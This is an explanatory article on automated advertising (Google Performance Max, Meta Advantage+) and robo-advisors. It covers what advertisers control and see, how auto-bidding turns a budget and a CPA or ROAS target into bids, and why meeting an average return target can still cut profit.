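# Automated advertising and portfolio management that take only a goal and a budget

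## What is handed over and what is kept

In goal-and-budget delegation, a person states an objective and an amount of money, and a system makes most of the other choices. Two large advertising products work this way: Google's Performance Max campaigns and Advantage+, the automated campaigns and settings of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. So do robo-advisors, online services that use algorithms to build and maintain an investment portfolio based on a client's answers to a questionnaire.

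Businesses have long hired agencies to buy advertising space, and savers have long paid managers to choose shares and bonds. With Performance Max and Advantage+, though, the company that sells the space also runs the software that decides how to divide the buyer's money across it. A robo-advisor can be in a similar position if it offers only its own company's funds. The *Investor Bulletin* on robo-advisers from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates U.S. securities markets, describes this as a conflict of interest that savers should ask about.

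### A shop with 3,000 dollars a month

An imaginary shop sells walking boots online and has $3,000 a month for advertising, or about $100 a day. It spends much of that money through auctions. Each time someone searches on Google or opens a page that carries Google ads, Google runs an auction for each position an ad could fill. The shop's bid is the most it will pay for a click, and it often pays less.

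When someone searches, Google first finds the advertisements whose keywords (words or phrases chosen by the advertiser) match the search. It drops the ineligible ones, such as those aimed at another country, and ranks the rest. The rank depends on the bid, the quality of the advertisement and the page it links to, and circumstances such as the searcher's location and device. A shop with a closely relevant advertisement can therefore appear above a rival that bid more.

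Suppose the $3,000 buys 2,000 clicks at $1.50 each, and 60 of those visitors buy boots. Each purchase is a conversion, an action the advertiser wants and records. Cost per acquisition (CPA) is spending divided by conversions, here $50. If the average order is $120, the conversions are worth $7,200. Return on ad spend (ROAS) is conversion value divided by spending, here 2.4. ROAS leaves out the shop's other costs. If each pair costs $70 to buy and ship, the 60 sales leave $3,000 after those costs, which only covers the advertising, so the shop makes no profit.

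These numbers also depend on attribution, the rule for crediting sales to advertisements. A customer may click a search advertisement, later watch a video advertisement and then buy the product. One rule gives all the credit to the last advertisement, and another divides it between the two. Under either rule, an advertisement can get credit for a sale that would have happened without it.

The owner of such a shop once did most of this work by hand. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, recalled in Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg* that advertisers had to produce their own creative (the text, images and video of an advertisement), decide whom to reach and do much of their own measurement. Meta's *Advantage+ shopping campaigns* describes the older practice on Meta of running several campaigns, each for its own segment of the audience.

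With Performance Max, the advertiser supplies a budget, business goals and the conversions to measure, and Google's software looks for customers, picks the advertisement and sets the bid, according to Google's *About Performance Max campaigns*. Advantage+ works similarly. According to Rijo's *Explaining Advantage+* (2026), the advertiser provides an objective, a budget, a country and some creative material, and the system decides who sees which version, where and at what price.

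| Choice | By hand | After delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | The owner lists the searches to appear for, such as "waterproof walking boots" | Software matches advertisements to searches; the owner may suggest themes and exclude words |
| Audiences | The owner defines who should see the advertisement | Software looks for likely buyers; the owner may offer hints |
| Placements | The owner picks sites, apps and positions | Software picks them; the owner may exclude some |
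| Bids | The owner sets a maximum price per click | Software bids in each auction; the owner may set a target CPA or ROAS |
| Creative | The owner writes and designs each advertisement | Software combines what the owner supplies and can generate more |
| Split between channels | The owner gives, say, $2,000 to search and $1,000 to video | Software divides a single budget, within any limits the platform lets the owner set |

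Mark Zuckerberg, whose company sells automated advertising, expects advertisers to keep even fewer decisions. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, from 2025, he described a future in which a business states its objective, connects its bank account and needs no creative, no targeting and no measurement beyond reading the results. The business would still decide what result it wants and how much to pay for it.

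### A saver with 10,000 dollars

A saver investing $10,000 by hand has fewer decisions to make: how much to put in shares and how much in bonds, which funds to buy, and when to trade. The resulting set of holdings is a portfolio. Many savers fill theirs with index funds, which hold the securities in a published index, such as one of large US companies, and aim to match its return rather than beat it. Many robo-advisors use exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade on a stock exchange. A large proportion of ETFs are index funds.

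A robo-advisor takes over most of that list. According to the SEC, it usually uses an online questionnaire to ask about the client's goals, investment horizon, income, other assets and risk tolerance, then creates and manages a portfolio based on the answers. Some services assign each client to one of only a few ready-made portfolios.

The service also rebalances the portfolio, trading to restore the intended proportions. If it puts $6,000 in shares and $4,000 in bonds, and the shares rise 20 percent while the bonds stay flat, shares make up $7,200 of $11,200, or about 64 percent. The software then sells $480 of shares and buys bonds to return to 60 percent. The saver did not order that trade but may owe tax on it, depending on the type of account.

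### Goals, constraints and execution

The user gives the system a goal and any constraints. The goal defines success, such as selling as many boots as possible. Constraints rule things out, such as spending more than $3,000 a month, showing ads outside Canada, or advertising on a particular website. The system handles execution, which is everything done to pursue the goal within those constraints, down to the bid in a single auction.

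In practice, objectives and constraints can overlap. Google lists a CPA or ROAS target as an example of an advertiser's "objective", but a target CPA of $50 works largely as a constraint on price. It can stop the software from buying a sale for $80, even if the owner would gladly pay that much.

Choosing which conversions to count is part of setting the goal, even though it looks like a technical setting. Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads Gives You More Channel Control* gives an invented example of a business that wants sales leads and counts completed forms. Google Search brings in 60 forms for $6,000, and Search Partners, other websites that carry Google's search advertisements, bring in 20 for $2,000, so each form costs $100 on either network. But 24 of the Google Search forms come from serious prospects, compared with only 2 of the Search Partners forms, so a useful lead costs $250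 from Google Search and $1,000 from Search Partners. Software whose goal is completed forms would rate the two networks equally, even though the business wants useful leads.

Some settings that look like constraints may also be only hints. In Facebook's early years, a business could ask to reach women aged 18 to 28 in one city, and its ads went to that group. Zuckerberg told Stripe that Meta now encourages advertisers to give such a preference as a "hint", because he thinks the software will probably find interested buyers better than they can. He told Stratechery that businesses can still insist on the limit. According to Rijo, most of what an advertiser enters about its audience in Advantage+ is a suggestion, and only location and minimum age are strict limits in practice.

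Meta (2025) counts a campaign as Advantage+ only if it uses the automated budget, audience and placement features together. Rijo notes that excluding one placement in the campaign's own settings therefore removes the whole campaign from the automated tier, but excluding it for the entire account does not.

### Visibility and control

Visibility is the user's ability to see what the system did and what it cost. Control is the ability to require, forbid or change what it does. A user can have one without the other, but advertisers tend to complain about both at once. Sam Clarke, head of search at the agency Crossmedia, told the trade publication Digiday that in the early days of Performance Max, "the lack of strategic levers and visibility was quite a frustration" (*Google quietly gives ground on PMax controls*).

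A report on where money went gives visibility alone. For dates after June 6, 2025, advertisers can look up the cost, conversions and conversion value of each channel in a Performance Max campaign, as set out in Google's *About the channel performance report for Performance Max*. The boot shop's owner might learn that Search took $1,500 and produced 40 sales, at $37.50 each, while YouTube took $900 and produced 9, at $100 each. She may well want to move the YouTube money to Search. Google's guidance in April 2026 was that advertisers "can't directly control budget allocation per channel". It suggested that they influence the split by supplying creative suited to the channels they prefer, or better information about their customers. None of that binds the software. (She could also be mistaken: $37.50 is the average cost of the Search sales so far, and the next ones may cost more.)

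Google has since added some control, announcing settings in October 2026 that let advertisers mark channels as high or low priority and cap spending on the low-priority ones, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads Introduces Channel Prioritization And Budget Allocation*. Market Business News' *Google Ads gives marketers a way to limit spending on secondary channels* reported that the settings were still rolling out in December. For Performance Max, the settings treat Search, YouTube, Discover, Gmail and Maps as one group, so the owner still cannot favour Search over YouTube, though she can limit Search Partners and the Display Network, the outside sites and apps that carry Google's display ads.

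A channel can take more than its capped share of a day's spending. Google calculates the cap from the daily budget, not actual spending, so a 10 percent cap on a $100 daily budget allows $10, which is a quarter of the total on a day when the campaign spends only $40. Google also promises only its best effort to stay within a cap, except that at 0 percent it will not spend on the channel at all, according to the help text quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Channel Prioritization and Budget Allocation*.

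The owner can bar her advertisements from particular pages, sites, apps and videos, but doing so doesn't show her where they run. The ban applies to Performance Max if she sets it for the whole account. Google told developers that Performance Max had no such setting for a single campaign, in a clarification quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Clarifies Docs Around Placement Exclusions After Confusion*.

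To decide which websites to ban, the owner has a placement report that counts how often her advertisements appeared in each place. It leaves out cost and sales, so she can ban a website without ever learning what she spent there or whether anyone who saw the advertisement bought boots. According to Google's *Find or create placement reports for your Performance Max campaigns*, the report also excludes Search, groups many of Google's own properties together and hides the names of sites whose publishers asked for anonymity. Google advises against using it to judge performance.

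The saver's position is closer to that of an advertiser with a channel report, because an account statement lists every fund and its value. Only some services let clients adjust a ready-made portfolio.

### Four questions to ask of each case

The same questions apply to a boot shop, a saver and a pension fund that hires a manager:

- Who chose the objective?
- Who can forbid an action?
- Who can see what was done?
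- Who can leave, and at what cost?

The user seldom sets the objective alone. A shop owner picks hers from Google's menu, which offers Performance Max for sales, leads, or local store visits and promotions, but not for profit after returns. A saver's objective comes partly from the questionnaire, and the SEC warns that a recommendation can be only as good as the information the service requests. If the questionnaire has no question about credit-card debt, the service won't advise the saver to pay that debt off first.

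The shop can stop its campaign at any time. Google points advertisers who want more manual control of search traffic to an ordinary Search campaign, which takes them out of Performance Max but keeps them on Google. The saver can sell or move the account, but may face closing or transfer fees and a tax bill. The SEC also suggests asking whether the service can freeze sales when markets are volatile, which would prevent nervous clients from selling when they most want to.

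The shop's larger loss from leaving automated bidding may depend on its competitors. If software bids better than people do, an owner who returns to bidding by hand will lose the best clicks to boot sellers who still use the software. People disagree about whether such competition forced advertisers and investors to delegate, or whether platform power, lost data, defaults and lower cost did more. They also disagree about whether users have given up only execution or also some of the choice of goals.

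## What Performance Max and Advantage+ ask for and what they decide

In an automated campaign, the software must follow some of the advertiser's entries, while others are only suggestions that it can override. For some decisions, the advertiser can't enter anything.

Google opened Performance Max to all advertisers in November 2021. Meta introduced the Advantage name in March 2022 for automated features it already had, and in August launched Advantage+ shopping campaigns for online shops. According to Rijo, an Advantage feature widens a choice the advertiser has made, while an Advantage+ feature replaces it, though most practitioners now ignore this distinction. Meta promoted the new campaigns by claiming, based on only 15 tests, that they cut the cost per purchase by 12 percent compared with advertisers' usual campaigns.

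| Decision | Performance Max | Advantage+ sales campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Command, from a short menu | Command, from a short menu |
| Budget | Command, as a daily average or a total | Command, for the whole campaign |
| Bid target | Optional target CPA or ROAS | Optional limit on cost or bid, or a minimum ROAS |
| Audience | Suggestion, apart from location and language | Mostly suggestion, apart from location and minimum age |
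| Placement | No choice needed; the owner can bar sites and limit some channels | No choice allowed within the campaign; the owner can exclude placements for the whole account |
| Creative | The owner supplies material; software combines it and can add more | The owner supplies material; software combines it and can add more |
| Landing page | Command, or a suggestion if final URL expansion is on | The owner supplies the destination; no condition of Advantage+ status covers it |

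### Choosing from the menu of goals

A new advertiser on Google can at first pick only one goal (sales, leads, or local store visits and promotions), according to Google's *Guide to getting started with Performance Max (for new users)*. She then chooses to maximize either the number of conversions or the total conversion value. If the boot shop records every order as a purchase and picks the number of conversions, a $6 pair of laces counts as much as a $200 pair of boots.

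Meta's Advantage+ also offers a short list of goals: sales, app promotion and leads. Meta added leads last and, according to PPC Land, finished rolling out the automated set-up for them in the third quarter of 2025.

Advertisers sometimes want a goal that the platform does not yet offer. In December 2026, Meta began letting app makers optimise for the value of purchases made over 28 days, up from a limit of seven, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Meta extends in-app purchase value optimisation window to 28 days*. The longer window matters for a game whose players spend nothing in the first week and a good deal in the fourth, because a seven-day goal can steer the software towards people who pay early. Playrix, a games company that tried the longer window, said that long-term value mattered more to it than first-week value, and that the new campaigns reached valuable players its seven-day campaigns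 had missed.

Meta credited the change with 60 percent more in-app purchases for Playrix, and with almost 5 percent higher ROAS in its own tests on Android phones. Because Meta chose to feature Playrix, the Playrix figure is weak evidence of what other advertisers will get. But Playrix's account shows that the company accepted a goal that differed from its own because none of the available goals was closer.

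### Budgets and recommended budgets

The daily budget in Performance Max is an average. With a budget of $100 a day, the software might spend $140 on a busy Saturday and $60 on a quiet Monday. The owner can instead set a total for the whole campaign, and Google's software will try to spread it over the length of the campaign.

Google's budget panel also recommends up to three daily budgets (Low, Medium and High), each with a forecast based on the campaign's settings and the account's history. Google describes the low figure as its recommended minimum and tells advertisers that choosing a higher one will make the campaign more effective. The owner can ignore all three, but the forecasts come from the company that will receive the money.

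On Meta, a campaign contains ad sets, which are groups of ads that share an audience and other settings. A business owner who sets budgets by hand might give $60 a day to an ad set for hikers and $40 to one for dog walkers. Advantage+ takes a single budget for the campaign and divides it between the ad sets, although the owner can still set a daily minimum or maximum for each.

A small budget can also limit the choice of goal. In *What I Learned Spending Thousands on Meta Ads* (2026), Sobrado, a former growth director, describes advertising his own app, which turns running routes into posters. He cites Meta's guidance that an ad set needs about 50 of its target events a week to leave its learning phase. The boot shop makes 60 sales a month, or about 14 a week. At $50 a sale, 50 sales would cost $2,500 a week, and the shop has about $700. It could choose a more common event as its goal, such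 as a visitor putting boots in the basket, but the software would then optimize for that instead of sales. Sobrado did something similar, counting steps such as creating an account or exporting an image and giving each a monetary value. He spent about $1,700 in the first month and reported sales of around $200 so far.

A bid target is optional in both products. In Performance Max, the owner can set a target CPA when the goal is maximum conversions, or a target ROAS when the goal is maximum conversion value. A target CPA is the average the owner wants to pay, so one sale can exceed a $50 target if others cost less. Meta offers a cost cap, a bid cap, a minimum ROAS, and an option that seeks the lowest cost with no cap, which it recommends. An Advantage+ campaign can use any of the four.

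### Performance Max takes hints about buyers

Google asks for audience signals, which are optional suggestions about who is likely to buy. They can include the shop's own customer data. For example, the software can use a list of past customers to look for other people who might buy. The owner can also enter search themes, such as "waterproof walking boots", to tell the software what her customers search for without limiting it to those searches.

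The advertiser can choose locations and languages, exclude brands, and list negative keywords, which are searches that must not trigger her advertisements. Most of her firm instructions are prohibitions. For example, she can keep her advertisement away from searches for "free boots", but if she adds "walking boots" as a search theme, the software does not have to bid on those searches.

Advertisers don't need to list channels. Google recommends Performance Max to advertisers who want results "without restricting where your ads appear". The bans on particular sites and the newer limits on secondary channels are exceptions.

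### Text, video and landing pages

The owner puts her text, images and video into asset groups, each built around a theme or a type of customer. She might make one for winter boots and another for children's boots. Google's software tests combinations from each group to find those that perform best. She approves the parts, but a customer may see a particular combination before she does.

Google can add its own parts to an advertisement. The text customisation setting generates headlines and descriptions from the shop's landing page, website and existing advertisements, and another setting generates videos. Google warns that a generated video may feature one product while the link leads to another. To avoid this, it advises the owner to limit the products in each asset group to those that fit the landing page.

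With final URL expansion on, Google may also replace the landing page the owner chose with another page from her site that better fits the search, and write a headline and description to match. Someone searching for women's size 5 boots might go straight to the women's range. That would probably help the customer, but it would bypass a clearance page the owner had chosen because she needed to empty her warehouse.

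A shop that has given Google a product feed (a file listing its products and their details) can start a campaign without supplying any creative material. Google may then generate the advertisements. To run the campaign from the feed alone, the owner has to skip every creative field at the start. Once she adds material by hand, Google enforces minimum requirements and she cannot go back to a feed-only campaign.

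### When a keyword campaign is also running

Many shops run Performance Max alongside an ordinary Search campaign, and both may be eligible for the same search. Google gives priority to the Search campaign if the search matches one of its exact-match keywords, the narrowest type. If the boot shop has "waterproof walking boots" as an exact-match keyword, someone who types those words should normally see the Search campaign's advertisement.

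The shop loses that protection with phrase-match and broad-match keywords, which cover a wider range of related searches, because Google gives them the same priority as search themes. For a search such as "boots for wet hills", the owner's broad-match keyword would not put her Search campaign ahead of a relevant theme in Performance Max.

Performance Max can show ads on searches for the shop's own name even when the owner's Search campaign includes that name as an exact-match keyword. Google says this can happen when the Search campaign has a limited budget or stricter targeting. People who search for the shop's name already know it, and some would have bought anyway, so counting their orders can make Performance Max look more effective than it is. To prevent this, the owner has to exclude her brand from Performance Max or add the name as a negative keyword.

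### The three conditions for Advantage+

Until 2025, a Meta advertiser chose between a manual campaign and a separate automated one. On May 29 of that year, Meta began replacing that choice with a single set-up, in which the settings determine whether a campaign counts as Advantage+. According to Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads*, a campaign has to meet three conditions:

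- **Budget:** the advertiser sets it for the whole campaign, with one of the supported bid strategies.
- **Audience:** at least one ad set uses Advantage+ audience, or has settings loose enough to qualify without it.
- **Placements:** no ad set selects or excludes placements.

Meta reports the result in a status field named `advantage_state`, which outside campaign management software can read but not change. The field's value is `ADVANTAGE_PLUS_SALES` if all three conditions hold for a sales campaign, and `DISABLED` if any of them fails.

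The audience condition is much easier to meet than the placement condition. Suppose the boot shop wants to spend no more than $20 a day on past customers. Meta's guide explains how to do this with two ad sets. The first has a daily cap and targets only the customer list, and the shop turns off the setting that would let the software look beyond it. The second excludes everyone on the list. Although the software must keep to the first ad set's audience, the campaign can still count as Advantage+ because the second is open enough. If either ad set excluded Messenger, though, the whole campaign would lose that status.

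Rijo's summary is that only location and minimum age are hard limits in practice. It is therefore a good guide to an ad set that uses Advantage+ audience, but too broad for a campaign with several ad sets. Meta's *Version 23.0* (2025) also describes using age range and gender as suggestions in an ad set. Mahon's *Marketing API* (2025) explained that new ad sets created through version 23 of Meta's programming interface have Advantage+ audience on unless the advertiser sets it explicitly.

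A campaign loses the status if any one condition fails, because the status describes all the conditions together. Meta calls the principle "liquidity", meaning that the software can move money to wherever results are cheapest only if budget, audience and placement are all open. If the shop excludes Instagram, money cannot go there even when Instagram has the cheapest sales. *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales and App* (Mahon, 2025) describes a campaign with the status as having reached "an optimal level of automation".

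Losing the status does not switch off the remaining automated features. In Meta's example of a campaign without the status, only the automated budget is off, while automated audience and placements stay on. Jon Loomer argues in *Advantage+ Campaign Creation*, a guide for advertisers, that the status has no "magic dust" and that Meta uses it, with a campaign score, to encourage people to keep the defaults. This is consistent with Meta's guide, which tells advertisers that a campaign moved to the new set-up with the same settings will perform similarly. For an owner with a good reason to exclude a placement, the sales she may lose there matter much more than the label. Social Media Today reports that Meta has also offered a compromise, in which a limited amount of spending goes to placements the advertiser would otherwise exclude.

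### How Meta's software picks an advertisement

The advertiser's settings determine which people an advertisement could reach. Meta's software then chooses among all the advertisements that could go to one person. AdExchanger's *Meta Has A New Ad Ranking System Built On LLMs* describes two stages in this choice. Tens of millions of advertisements may be available when someone opens Facebook or Instagram. A retrieval system named Andromeda first cuts them to a shortlist, which Rijo says numbers in the thousands. A larger model, which needs too much computation to run on every advertisement while the page loads, then ranks the shortlist and picks the advertisement to show.

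Meta uses GEM, its other much-publicised system, to train the smaller models that rank advertisements on Facebook, in Instagram's short videos and elsewhere. Matt Steiner, a Meta vice president responsible for advertising infrastructure and ranking, told AdExchanger that GEM does not pick advertisements itself. The version announced in October 2026 uses twice as much of each user's history as the previous one.

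A new advertisement is difficult for these models because nobody has clicked on it yet. Meta's earlier models learned largely from the records of particular advertisements and campaigns, which change all the time. In October, Meta announced GenRecs, a system in which a language model reads an advertisement's text and images and describes the product by attributes such as brand, colour and style. The models can then apply what they have learned about similar boots to a new advertisement for boots. Steiner said this shortens the learning period but does not remove it.

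Andromeda and GEM are part of Meta's general advertising system, and advertisers don't need to change any settings to use them. If an owner turns Advantage+ off and limits her advertisement to women aged 25 to 40 in Canada, Meta still decides which of those women see it.

### Zuckerberg's objective and bank account

Zuckerberg also told Meta's shareholders at their annual meeting in May 2025 that, in the "not-too-distant future", a business would state its objective and price and connect its bank account, and then "we just do the rest for them". eWeek's *Meta to Fully Automate Ad Creation in ‘Redefinition’ of Industry, Says Zuckerberg* (2025) takes the remark from the Wall Street Journal. The end-of-2026 deadline came from the Journal's own report of Meta's plans, in which a business would upload a product image and set a budget, and AI would make the advertisements and decide who should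 see them.

EMARKETER's *Meta launches 11 new AI ad tools at Cannes Lions 2025* (2025) reports that Zuckerberg's forecast drew criticism and that other Meta executives soon talked more about partnership than replacement. He nevertheless repeated the forecast on Meta's third-quarter earnings call that year, as Marketing Dive reported. He also put the annual rate of revenue from Meta's end-to-end AI advertising tools, including Advantage+, above $60 billion. Marketing Brew's *How media buyers are navigating higher ad prices on Meta* quotes Meta's finance chief as giving a figure of over $75 billion for Advantage+ by the second quarter of 2026. Advertisers clearly use the tools heavily, but we can't tell from these figures how many businesses let Meta make every decision.

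Meta was already automating the production of advertisements in October 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported that it was adding free AI tools for images and other advertising content to Ads Manager, the service businesses use to run their campaigns. Its largest step towards Zuckerberg's description came in June 2026, when it presented an "end-to-end creative solution" at the Cannes Lions advertising festival. The tool shows which advertisements are working, generates new ones and tests them. A feature called brand memory learns a company's identity and tone from its past advertisements. According to PPC Land (2026), the tool was still in testing, with a wider release planned for the following months. Hutchinson (2026) reported that only selected advertisers would get it at first.

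Meta also planned to change its sales campaigns that summer so that advertisers would no longer choose between types of advertisement. Its software would instead assemble an advertisement for each viewer from each product's title, price, availability and description. TechRadar's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026) described the advertiser's remaining job as the managerial one of supplying product data, brand material and other context. Digiday also saw the June tools as a move towards a more automated system, but noted that marketers still complained about Advantage+.

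In October, Meta gave its business assistant, a chatbot that advises advertisers, more memory of their past campaigns and stated goals. It was also testing a way for companies to upload their strategy and brand guidelines (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week*). *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager* (Engage, 2026) described new AI agents for creating and improving campaigns. Businesses can also use outside agents, since Meta opened its advertising system to Claude and ChatGPT in April. In July, Meta (2026) announced a way to set rules for such agents across many accounts. An agency that used to adjust bids for 200 clients could instead decide what an agent may do in all their accounts.

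The announced tools need more than an objective and a bank account. They also depend on product information and past creative, which Zuckerberg's short version leaves out, and some important parts were still in testing when Meta presented them. Sobrado's account, published in November 2026, describes what one small advertiser still had to do. He had Claude produce many versions of an advertisement and let Meta test them, but he decided which events to count and what each was worth. He also advises talking to customers to find the right product and price.

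### Similar products on other platforms

Microsoft sells a close equivalent, also called Performance Max, which runs one campaign across all of Microsoft's advertising space and can send customers to different pages of a site. Microsoft Advertising's *Providing more transparency for your Performance Max campaigns* (2026) announced a report of clicks, conversions and spending for each website, which is more than Google's placement report contains. TikTok's Smart+ and Pinterest's Performance+ also automate much of campaign management. Malik's *Meta, TikTok Unveil More Powerful Tools To Generate Video Ads Through AI* describes TikTok tools that turn pictures and text into video advertisements. Amazon's Responsive eCommerce Creative covers less of the process, and Amazon Ads (2026) presented it as a way to generate display advertisements that adapt to the placement, the device and what the shopper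 seems to want.

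## How a stated goal becomes a bid

An advertising auction needs a bid each time an advertisement could be shown, but the boot shop's owner has given only a budget and perhaps a target CPA or ROAS for the whole campaign. Automated bidding software sets each bid to serve her goal within her budget. Researchers, many of them employed by advertising platforms, have published the mathematics in detail.

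*Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, describes how the goals became more elaborate. In the oldest products, the advertiser gave a daily budget and keywords, and the software bought as many clicks as it could. Target CPA came later, and target ROAS then extended it to conversions of different values. A few lines of algebra are enough to turn any of these three goals into a bid.

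### Two limits and one objective

Suppose the software knows every opportunity it will meet today. For each one, v is what showing the advertisement is worth to the owner, p is the price, and x is 1 if the software buys the opportunity and 0 if it doesn't. B is the budget, and T is the target ratio of value to cost. If Σ means a sum over all the day's opportunities, the problem is to

maximise Σ vx

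subject to Σ px ≤ B

and Σ vx ≥ T × Σ px.

The first limit keeps spending within the budget. The second is the ROAS target. If T is 2, the total value of what the software buys must be at least twice its total cost.

Cost appears only in the limits, so buying $1,000 of sales for $400 scores no better than buying them for $500 if the target is $2 of sales per $1 spent. Economists usually assume that a buyer wants the largest difference between value and cost. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that maximizing this difference would require advertisers to express value in money, which can be difficult.

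To turn the problem into a bid, we attach a multiplier to each limit. The budget multiplier, λ, is the extra value the software could win with one more dollar of budget. The return multiplier, μ, is the extra value it could win if the total could fall short of the target by one dollar of value. Neither can be negative, and a multiplier is zero when its limit isn't holding the software back. Adding the two limits to the objective gives

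Σ vx + λ(B − Σ px) + μ(Σ vx − T × Σ px).

Apart from λB, which doesn't depend on what the software buys, each opportunity contributes

x × [(1 + μ)v − (λ + μT)p].

The software should buy whenever the bracket is positive, which means whenever p is less than v × (1 + μ) / (λ + μT). In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so p is the best rival bid. The software can therefore bid the threshold itself, and it will win exactly the opportunities it should buy:

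**bid = v × (1 + μ) / (λ + μT)**

Aggarwal and colleagues reach the same formula in different notation. They show that, with the right multipliers, bidding by this formula does as well as choosing among the day's opportunities after seeing them all.

Suppose a click is worth $6 to the shop. If only the budget matters, μ is zero and the bid is v/λ, so a λ of 3 gives a bid of $2. If only a ROAS target of 2 matters, λ is zero, and a μ of 1 gives a bid of $6, twice the $3 at which the click alone would meet the target. If neither limit matters, the formula divides by zero, because the software should buy everything on offer at any price.

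The formula depends on the type of auction. In a first-price auction, which Google adopted for its ad exchange in 2019, the winner pays what it bid. Bidding $6 when the best rival bids $2 would waste almost $4, so the software has to bid lower, and the best bid is no longer the same multiple of value in every auction.

### Where the predicted values come from

A machine-learning model predicts what each click will be worth. If it predicts a 5 percent chance that a searcher will place a $120 order, her click is worth $6. A click from a searcher with a 1 percent chance of placing the same order is worth $1.20. If the formula sets bids at half of value, the shop bids $3 for the first click and 60 cents for the second.

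When an advertiser sets a target CPA, the target replaces the order value. *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2023) values a click at the target multiplied by the probability that the click leads to a conversion. At the shop's average conversion rate of 3 percent, a $50 target makes a click worth $1.50.

The bidder has little information when it bids. In the set-up of *Auto-bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), it receives the features of the request before bidding, and receives the auction result and the price it paid only afterwards. A purchase may follow days later or not at all.

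*Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) divides an advertiser's valuation into relative amounts, which the platform predicts, and a single scaling factor, which comes from the advertiser's target. If the owner raises her ROAS target from 2 to 3, her bids generally fall by the same proportion, so the bid for the searcher with the 5 percent chance is still five times the bid for the other searcher. The owner can influence the relative amounts by supplying different conversion values, but the platform's model still estimates the probabilities.

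If the model overestimates everyone's chance of buying by the same proportion, sales will fall short and the software will lower all its bids. If the model overestimates that chance only for people who watch hiking videos, the campaign can meet its overall target while paying too much for ads shown to them. The model also learns from recorded sales, including those the advertising didn't cause.

### Pacing during the day

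The right multipliers depend on opportunities that haven't arrived yet, so the software starts with estimates and corrects them. Engineers call this pacing. In the version that Balseiro and colleagues study, the software updates both multipliers after each auction. For a general target T, the rules are

new λ = λ × exp[−η × (B/n − amount paid)]

new μ = μ × exp[−α × (value won − T × amount paid)],

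where n is the number of auctions expected that day, and η and α are small numbers that control how fast the multipliers change. With $100 and 10,000 expected auctions, the shop can spend an average of one cent per auction. If it spends faster than that, λ rises and later bids fall. If purchases return less than the target, μ rises and moves the bids closer to v/T, the price at which each purchase would meet the target by itself.

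Software often makes these corrections in batches. *A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a paper from TikTok's owner ByteDance, describes intervals ranging from a few seconds to several minutes. The method sets a spending goal for the next interval by multiplying the remaining budget by the share of the remaining auctions expected in that interval. If the shop has $30 left at noon and expects 5 percent of the remaining auctions in the next few minutes, the goal is $1.50. The software then uses recent bids and spending to find a bid that should spend about that much.

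Pacing software stops bidding when the budget runs out, but it usually tolerates some shortfall against the return target. Balseiro and colleagues simulated 10,000 campaigns, using data modelled on a large platform's auctions. With the best-coordinated method, 62 percent of campaigns met their target, and 13 percent overshot their permitted cost by more than half. When one system set a bid for the return target and a second system then adjusted it for the budget, only 11 percent met the target. Platforms may have separate systems because budget pacing is the older service, and different teams often run the two. The simulation doesn't measure how often live campaigns miss their targets, but it does show that an advertiser can rely on a budget of $100 much more than on a target CPA of $50.

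Rivals' software also adjusts its bids, which changes the prices the shop faces. Aggarwal and colleagues describe work showing that, with only three automated bidders, the multipliers can cycle and never settle.

Much recent research replaces the simple update rules with models trained on records of past bidding. These models usually still adjust multipliers in a formula like the one above. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) reports a 22-day test of one such model on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, with 300,000 advertisers who had ROAS targets. The value of goods sold was 5.1 percent higher than with a similar earlier model. That is a sizeable gain in the stated goal, but we can't infer from it how the advertisers' profits changed.

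Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-free Adaptation*, try to infer what each advertiser wants from its bidding history. They argue that two advertisers with the same target CPA may have different preferences. This is plausible, as one shop may want steady sales while another wants to clear its stock quickly. But if software placed the earlier bids, the history reflects how that software bids as well as what the advertiser wants.

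### The average return and the last sale

Like a target CPA, a ROAS target applies to an average, so cheap sales can offset expensive ones. Suppose three ad opportunities cost $1, $4 and $8, and each would bring the shop $10 in revenue. The ROAS target is 2, and the budget covers all three. The goods cost half of the revenue, so each sale earns $5 before advertising.

| Sales bought | Total revenue | Total advertising cost | ROAS | Return on the last sale | Profit |
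|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 | $1 | 10 | 10 | $4 |
| First two | $20 | $5 | 4 | 2.5 | $5 |
| All three | $30 | $13 | 2.3 | 1.25 | $2 |

The software buys all three sales, because $30 of revenue for $13 is the most it can get while staying above the target. The third sale returns only $1.25 of revenue for each dollar spent. It adds $5 of profit before advertising but costs $8 in advertising, so the owner's total profit falls from $5 to $2 even though the software has met the goal she set.

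At a 50 percent margin, an advertisement breaks even when it returns $2 in revenue per dollar spent. A target of 2 keeps the average return at or above that level, but her profit depends on whether each additional sale earns more than the advertising spent to get it. Reporting profit to the platform instead of revenue wouldn't fix this by itself, because the three sales would then be worth $15, which still meets a target of 1 on $13 of spending.

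The same thing can happen over a day. In the method that Chen and colleagues describe, the software recalculates the permitted cost per conversion from what remains. If the boot shop has $100 and a limit of $50 per sale, it needs two sales. If the first takes only $40 of spending, the limit for the second rises to the remaining $60, so the owner doesn't keep the $10 she saved on the first.

An owner could avoid the bad sale by setting a target of 3, since all three sales together return only 2.3. But the right target depends on prices she doesn't know in advance. If all three opportunities cost $4 the next day, each would make a profit of $1, but a target of 3 would rule them all out because each returns only 2.5. Paying up to $5 for any sale would be the right choice on both days.

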